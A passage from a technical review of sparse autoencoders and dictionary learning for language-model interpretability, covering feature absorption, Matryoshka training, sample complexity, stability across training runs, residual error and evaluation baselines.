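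Changing only the decoder cannot reduce this error, because (½, ½) is the average of the two features. Small changes to the encoder alone do not help either. Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that whenever a division of the features among the atoms puts several features on one atom, and some encoder can produce that division, a corresponding spurious partial minimum exists. Their explanation fits the practice of resampling dead atoms, and their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reached a lower final loss with resampling than without it.

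They apply the result to absorption with the example of an atom that responds to four breeds of dog. They prove that if an encoder can produce that grouping, an encoder can also produce one in which some breed activates its own atom instead of the shared one. This shows that absorption is possible at a partial minimum, but not that training tends to end there or that absorption is worse than the alternative.

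The theory also relies on features being extremely sparse. It replaces the loss with one that counts only tokens on which a single feature is active, so it leaves out tokens with both "dog" and "animal", where the merged atom lowers the loss. For n features, each active with probability 1/n, the theorem's bound on the error of this replacement equals the largest possible reconstruction error, so features must be much rarer for the bound to be useful. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, each of the 1,000 features is active 1% of the time, which is ten times more often than 1/n.

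Feature anchoring, the proposed remedy, holds some atoms near directions already known. On the benchmark, it raised the share of other features recovered by a TopK SAE from 84.9% to 87.6%, and by a BatchTopK SAE from 84.8% to 89.4%. These gains are modest for a method that requires knowing some features in advance, and the objective still favors merged atoms.

### Matryoshka training

A more direct reply to absorption is to change the objective. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compute one code but reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first m₁ atoms, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* writes it, each reconstruction is

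x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = D_{1:mᵢ} z_{1:mᵢ} + b,

and the loss adds up their errors.

In the dog example, if the first reconstruction uses only the "animal" atom, its squared error on a dog token is 2 when that atom is inactive on dogs and 1 when it is active. Keeping the features separate therefore lowers the error by 1 but raises the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, so it gives a lower total loss whenever λ is below 1.7. Without this extra reconstruction, the merged atom gives the lower loss for any positive λ.

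Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference on synthetic data with parent and child features. In an ordinary SAE with exactly as many atoms as true features, the parent's atom stayed off whenever a child was active, which did not happen in the Matryoshka SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the SAEBench results for Gemma-2-2B, in which Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations about as well as other designs, with substantially less absorption and splitting. Their scores on the downstream tests also stay steady or improve as the dictionary grows. The same paper notes that the nested losses add computation and do not ensure that separate training runs find the same features.

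Matryoshka training introduces its own distortion. The small first dictionary leaves the children unexplained, so tilting the parent atom towards them reduces its reconstruction error, as in Dorrell's "labrador" case. If cats and dogs are equally common, the best single atom for reconstructing both is (0.85, 0.53), not (1, 0). The full reconstruction pulls the atom back towards (1, 0), and the tilt is smaller when each child is a small share of its parent. Zhang and colleagues also predict that specific atoms drop out sooner, because once a parent atom is fixed, activating a child's atom lowers the loss only if λ is below α², a lower threshold than in an ordinary dictionary.

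Valentin and colleagues adapted the idea to DB-KSVD. They divide the atoms into groups of exponentially increasing size and give each group an equal share of the k active atoms. They train the first group to reconstruct the activations, the second to reconstruct the errors left by the first, and so on. After training, a single round of matching pursuit encodes each activation using the whole dictionary.

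This differs from the SAE version because later groups never influence earlier ones, so nothing corrects a tilted parent. With one atom per group, the procedure would reduce to PCA. The larger groups used in practice evidently avoid most of this problem, since absorption and interpretability still improved. But scores for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal fell slightly. Valentin and colleagues report similar trends when SAEs adopt the Matryoshka structure, which suggests that the trade-off comes from the structure rather than the training algorithm.

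The Matryoshka structure also lowers coherence. Plain DB-KSVD dictionaries contain many atoms that are almost parallel to another atom, especially at small k, and the Matryoshka version has far fewer. SAEs improve similarly. The dog example explains part of this drop in coherence. A merged atom has an inner product of 0.71 with its parent, and two merged atoms with the same parent have an inner product of 0.5, while the separate directions are perpendicular. The example does not explain pairs with inner products close to 1, which look more like duplicates.

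Valentin and colleagues suggest that lower coherence explains the better interpretability scores, but say it is unclear whether the benefit comes from more accurate codes or from better atoms. Using a stronger solver to code the same activations with each dictionary would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Atoms with several dimensions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* takes another approach, in which each dictionary unit can be a small subspace instead of a single direction. Suppose a unit contains both "animal" and "dog", and its penalty is the length of its coefficient vector. A dog token then has the coefficients (1, 1), which activate one unit and give a penalty of 1.41, the same as for the merged atom. Merging therefore no longer lowers the penalty, and the unit is active on both cats and dogs.

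This works only if the model learns during training to put the related features in the same unit. Rotating the axes inside the unit also does not change the penalty, so the penalty does not single out the "dog" direction from the others in the subspace. A researcher who wants to detect dogs still has to find that direction another way, such as with a probe trained on labelled examples.

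## Judging a learned dictionary: samples, stability and use

No one has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so every check is indirect. Because reconstruction error can be low even when the atoms are wrong, researchers also check whether the data could determine the atoms, whether a second training run produces the same ones, and whether they are useful.

### How many samples do the atoms need?

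Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, derived a lower bound on the error of any learning method, however much computation it uses. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of true atoms plus Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate. They also assume that every set of k atoms is equally likely to be active, that the coefficients are independent with equal variance, and that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. They need Gaussian coefficients only for a separate bound for very noisy data, although Valentin and colleagues describe the first bound as assuming them too.

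Once the number of activations, N, is large enough, their bound is approximately

total squared error ≥ m² / (1,600 × SNR × N).

The left side is the sum of the squared distances between the learned and true atoms. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared length of Dz divided by that of the noise. Quadrupling the number of atoms requires sixteen times as much data to keep the total error fixed.

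A simple estimate shows where the m² comes from. Suppose all the codes are known. Each atom appears in about Nk/m activations. Subtracting the other atoms' contributions from one of these activations and dividing by the coefficient gives the atom plus noise with a squared length of about k/SNR. Averaging over all the atom's uses reduces the squared error to m/(SNR × N). Summing over the m atoms gives m²/(SNR × N), which matches the bound up to a constant.

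The quadratic rule has one factor of m because each atom is used less often in a larger dictionary, and a second only because the total error covers more atoms. Keeping the average error per atom fixed therefore requires the data to grow in proportion to m, so the quadratic rule is too strict when the aim is to recover individual atoms. Even the linear rule requires sixteen times the data for sixteen times the atoms, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the loss on GPT-4 levelled off after a sixfold increase in data.

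The Stanford AI Lab's post on DB-KSVD reverses the relation between samples and atoms, stating that the number of recoverable atoms grows with the square of the number of samples. It also says that the number of recoverable atoms per activation grows with d², but the paper it summarises gives √d.

The bound indicates how the number of activations needed grows, but not how many are needed in practice. For 16,384 atoms, an SNR of 3 and an average squared error of 0.01 per atom (an inner product of 0.995 with the true atom), the bound is only 341 activations. With k = 32, these contain 10,912 non-zero coefficients, fewer than one per atom. Seeing every atom at least once takes about (m/k) ln m ≈ 5,000 activations, a requirement that Jung and colleagues also discuss.

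Known guarantees of success require many more samples. Jung and colleagues cite clustering methods that need on the order of m² log m samples when codes are extremely sparse and atoms overlap little. For the lasso objective with noisy data, they cite a result that requires m³d samples, so four times the atoms would take 64 times the data. These amounts are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work.

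The lower bound applies to both SAEs and classical methods, but it assumes that all atoms are used equally often. This is unrealistic because the extra atoms in a larger dictionary tend to be used rarely, so they need more data than the rest.

### What more data achieves in practice

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on three language models. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was already close to the reference at 5 million and closer still at 25 million. Sparse probing scores changed little. Scores for automated interpretability, spurious correlation removal and attribute disentanglement rose in some settings and fell in others.

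Absorption did not fall systematically with more data either. This is expected if absorption lowers the training objective, because more data then only makes the SAE better at minimising the wrong objective.

The atoms changed much more. The researchers matched each small-data SAE one-to-one with its reference, once by encoder rows and once by atoms. They counted a pair as strictly shared if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

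| Training activations | ReLU: matchings agree | ReLU: strictly shared | BatchTopK: matchings agree | BatchTopK: strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

An SAE can therefore score almost as well as its reference even when its atoms are largely different. Two atoms matched below the strict threshold can also have different meanings. In one example, an atom for words about medicine and disease matched one for mathematical expressions and code.

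Some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point. In two of the three example pairs, the matched atoms had the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. Some of the disagreement may come from short training. According to the paper, each activation is used once and the number of training steps is fixed, but both can't be true at its batch size of 2,048, because five million activations fill 2,441 batches and the reference run's 500 million fill about 244,000. A second run on 500 million activations, starting from different random weights, would show how much agreement is possible.

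Sampling also saves less computation than the sample sizes suggest, because Ghosh and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each buffer, and the language model still had to process all the text. The smallest sample therefore came from far more documents than five million consecutive tokens would.

They also tried choosing activations for variety, always adding the one farthest from those already selected. This favoured long activations, and those in the smallest Gemma sample were 29% longer than average. The method beat random selection on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but its dictionaries reconstructed activations less well. A dictionary can therefore score higher on interpretability while representing typical activations less accurately.

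### Near-identical atoms

Recovering the right code also depends on how much the atoms overlap. Valentin and colleagues measured each atom's largest inner product with any other atom in plain DB-KSVD dictionaries of 4,096 atoms for Gemma-2-2B. The distribution had a distinct spike near 1, which means some atoms were almost exact copies of others.

A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.99 reduces the classical guarantee to k < ½(1 + 1/0.99) = 1.005, or one active atom. Any pair at or above 1/3 has the same effect, so the SAEs in which Mudide and colleagues found no pair above 0.9 could fail the condition just as badly. The guarantee therefore provides no assurance about a dictionary with even one moderately similar pair, whichever algorithm learned it.

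The harm done by near-duplicate atoms depends on how similar they are. Suppose one of two similar atoms accounts for 5% of an activation's squared length, and random noise spread over 2,304 dimensions accounts for a quarter. Given the rest of the code and the fact that one of the two atoms is active, a solver would almost never pick the wrong one at an inner product of 0.9, but would do so about 6% of the time at 0.99 and 32% of the time at 0.999. These mistakes hardly affect reconstruction, but they make near-duplicates a real problem for anyone using a single atom as a detector.

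### Do two training runs find the same atoms?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 atoms shared only 30% of their atoms. The pattern held across several layers, three language models, two datasets and several designs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but should not be taken as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

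Xiangchen Song and colleagues took a more favourable view in a position paper the same year. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song's group argued that TopK SAEs are stable when judged by the cosine similarity between matched atoms.

The two findings conflict less than they seem, because an average similarity and a count of shared atoms measure different things. An average of 0.81 could mean that every atom scores 0.81, or that 60% match perfectly and the rest score 0.53. Dictionary size may matter too, since Nelson and colleagues measured that average for TopK SAEs with only 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M.

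Even this fairly stable dictionary gave unstable codes. Of the atoms active in either run, only 40% were active in both. With 40 active atoms per token in each run, about 23 were the same.

Later work suggests that the unstable atoms may matter less than one would expect from their number. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that these atoms carry little information for reconstruction or prediction and fall into small subspaces that recur between runs. Two runs may therefore produce the same plane with different axes, so a claim about the plane could be reproducible even if a claim about one of its atoms is not.

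Dhor and Chen trace the instability to the objective, which depends only on one layer's activations and not on how the model produces or uses them. If they are right, K-SVD and the online method have the same problem, since they minimise the same kind of error. But a one-layer objective can be enough when the data really are sparse sums of atoms. Nelson and colleagues got almost identical dictionaries and codes from separate runs on synthetic data of this kind. The instability on language models must therefore come partly from the activations or training, not only from the objective's restriction to one layer. Stability tests of classical methods on the same activations would help separate these causes.

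### Why a stable dictionary does not fix the codes

Two SAEs could have exactly the same atoms and still disagree about which are active. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a constructed dictionary, and a version in two dimensions shows the idea. Take the atoms

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and, up to rounding, 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. These two codes share no atoms, but each has two active atoms and no error, so a limit of k = 2 does not distinguish them. An L1 penalty is lower for the second code because its coefficients add up to 1.5, compared with 2 for the first. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

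The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Its construction puts all the atoms in a k-dimensional space, unlike any useful dictionary for a language model. Nelson and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules out the problem and that they could measure on a trained SAE.

Their condition is an approximate version of the restricted isometry property that covers only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Let S be the set of all atoms active in either of two activations. The condition requires

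(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z that uses only atoms in S. If two codes, z and z′, reconstruct the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ uses only atoms from the two codes, so the left inequality forces it to be zero whenever δ is below 1.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two separately trained SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, if both meet this condition and have low error. The data must also be varied enough that, for every atom, two independent activations sometimes share that atom and no other. A strict hierarchy breaks this rule, because any two codes with "dog" active would also share "animal". After the paper was accepted, the researchers found a gap in the proof while using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help translate it into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They closed the gap by strengthening another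 assumption about variety.

The guarantee is weak at the errors SAEs reach today. Suppose two encoders share one dictionary, and each leaves a squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, as the TopK SAE did on average for Pythia-160M. Their reconstructions can then be up to 0.81 apart. Even with 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, decoding can shrink the squared length of a code to about 0.46 times its original value, so the codes could be 1.2 apart, more than the length of the activation. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing what would have to improve.

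### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed signed coefficients through AbsTopK, added a penalty for violating the approximate condition, and in one version replaced the encoder with the five-step one. The penalty is a small multiple of

R = the average, over atoms in S, of the summed squared inner products with the other atoms in S.

R is zero when the atoms in S are perpendicular. To save compute, the method chooses S from a single activation instead of comparing pairs. S contains the 2k atoms with the largest absolute scores on that activation, since these are the most likely to interfere. The method then estimates R with one random vector.

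The table shows results on Pythia-160M. Overlap is again the share of active atoms common to both runs, first with the SAE's own encoder and then with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). The last column gives the distance between the two runs' codes relative to their average length.

| SAE | Squared error | R | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, OMP | Distance between codes |
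|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 |
| AbsTopK + penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| AbsTopK + penalty + five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 |

Signed codes improved stability the most, raising the number of active atoms that two runs share from about 23 to 31 out of 40. The penalty reduced R to near the 0.103 expected for random directions and made OMP's codes more consistent, but it made the encoder's codes less consistent on this model. On the image model DINOv2, however, it raised the encoder's overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

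The five-step version has the lowest error, but its overlap is lower than that of the ordinary TopK SAE. But its codes differ less between runs than TopK's do, so the runs probably disagree mostly about atoms with small coefficients. No version has both lower error and higher overlap than TopK on Pythia-160M, although the paper presents them as improving reconstruction and stability.

OMP gave less consistent codes than the encoder in every row. This is a concern for classical methods, because a stronger solver can amplify small differences between two dictionaries. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because these dictionaries were trained with an encoder, not OMP.

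Stability also did not make the SAEs more useful on standard tests. Sparse probing accuracy was 0.909 for TopK and between 0.906 and 0.908 for the others. Stability and usefulness are evidently separate, at least for concepts as easy to detect as these.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Adding atoms lowers the reconstruction error, but the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 levels off above zero, however many atoms are added. Engels and colleagues call all the unexplained variance "dark matter" and examined what it consists of. Using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations, they fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the activation, then tested it on held-out activations.

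Part of the error should be linearly predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation is a·f₁ + b·f₂ for two perpendicular features, and the dictionary has an atom only for f₁. The error is then b·f₂, the activation's projection onto f₂, which is a linear function of the activation. An error from choosing the wrong atoms depends on the activation in a more complicated way.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector in the SAEs tested. It explained less in wider dictionaries, as expected if they contain atoms for features that smaller ones miss. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew over several orders of magnitude with the number of active atoms fixed. The larger SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

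This remainder does not appear to consist of ordinary features that more atoms would capture. SAEs trained on it had higher errors and less interpretable atoms than SAEs trained on the linear part of the error. It still affects the language model's predictions, since inserting either part of the error into the model's computation raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

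Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit on the same dictionaries hardly reduced the nonlinear error, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause. The error may therefore affect any sparse linear dictionary, including one from K-SVD. One possible cause is that part of the activation has a structure too dense for a few active directions to describe, which is how Gao and colleagues explained the remainder in their curve. The evidence is indirect because all the dictionaries came from SAE training. Repeating the analysis with DB-KSVD would test the idea directly.

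Engels and colleagues predicted the error more successfully from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, so some of what a dictionary misses at one layer can be recovered from codes elsewhere in the network.

### Random transformers and simple probes

A dictionary might also score well for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability scores and the usual measures of SAE quality were similar for the random and trained transformers.

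A transformer with random weights still receives real text, and its activations still depend on the current token. An atom that responds to one particular word would be easy to describe, and the description would predict its activity well, even if the network had learned nothing.

The result mainly shows a weakness in the score, which affects any dictionary judged by it. DB-KSVD or ITDA could find word-specific atoms in a random network just as an SAE does. A high score therefore shows that an atom has a recognisable pattern of activity, but not that the pattern comes from training the network. Reporting the score alongside the score for a copy of the same model with random weights would show how much training contributes.

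The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE codes help to detect concepts in activations. They chose conditions in which a ready-made set of concepts should help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. They compared SAE-based classifiers with simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods gave no consistent improvement.

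The sparse probing test in SAEBench could not have revealed this, because it ranks dictionaries against one another. It also separates them poorly, since accuracy barely changed across the four SAEs in the table above, or when the amount of training data varied a hundredfold in experiments by Ghosh and colleagues.

One reason to expect this result is that a code is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain information about a concept that the activation lacks, and it loses whatever the reconstruction misses. A dictionary can therefore help a classifier only by making the concept easier to learn from the available examples. This limit applies to every dictionary learning method, including K-SVD and ICA, although the measured results cover only SAEs. Another kind of dictionary could do better if its atoms matched the labelled concepts more closely.

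Some of the 2026 work tests dictionaries on tasks where a classifier on one token's activation is a weak baseline. The slow atoms of Luo and colleagues tracked a prompt injection over hundreds of tokens, and the passage-level dictionaries of Wang and colleagues detected backtracking that token-level SAEs missed. These uses are more promising, but much of the benefit could come from using information from more tokens. A comparable simple baseline would be a classifier trained on a running average of the raw activations.

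Classification tests also require someone to know which concept to look for and to have labelled examples of it. They don't measure whether a dictionary helps people find concepts that no one thought to label, which is the stronger reason to use one. To measure this, researchers could hide a known behaviour in a model, give one group of investigators a dictionary and another group simpler tools, and compare how often each group finds the behaviour and confirms it by changing the model's activations.
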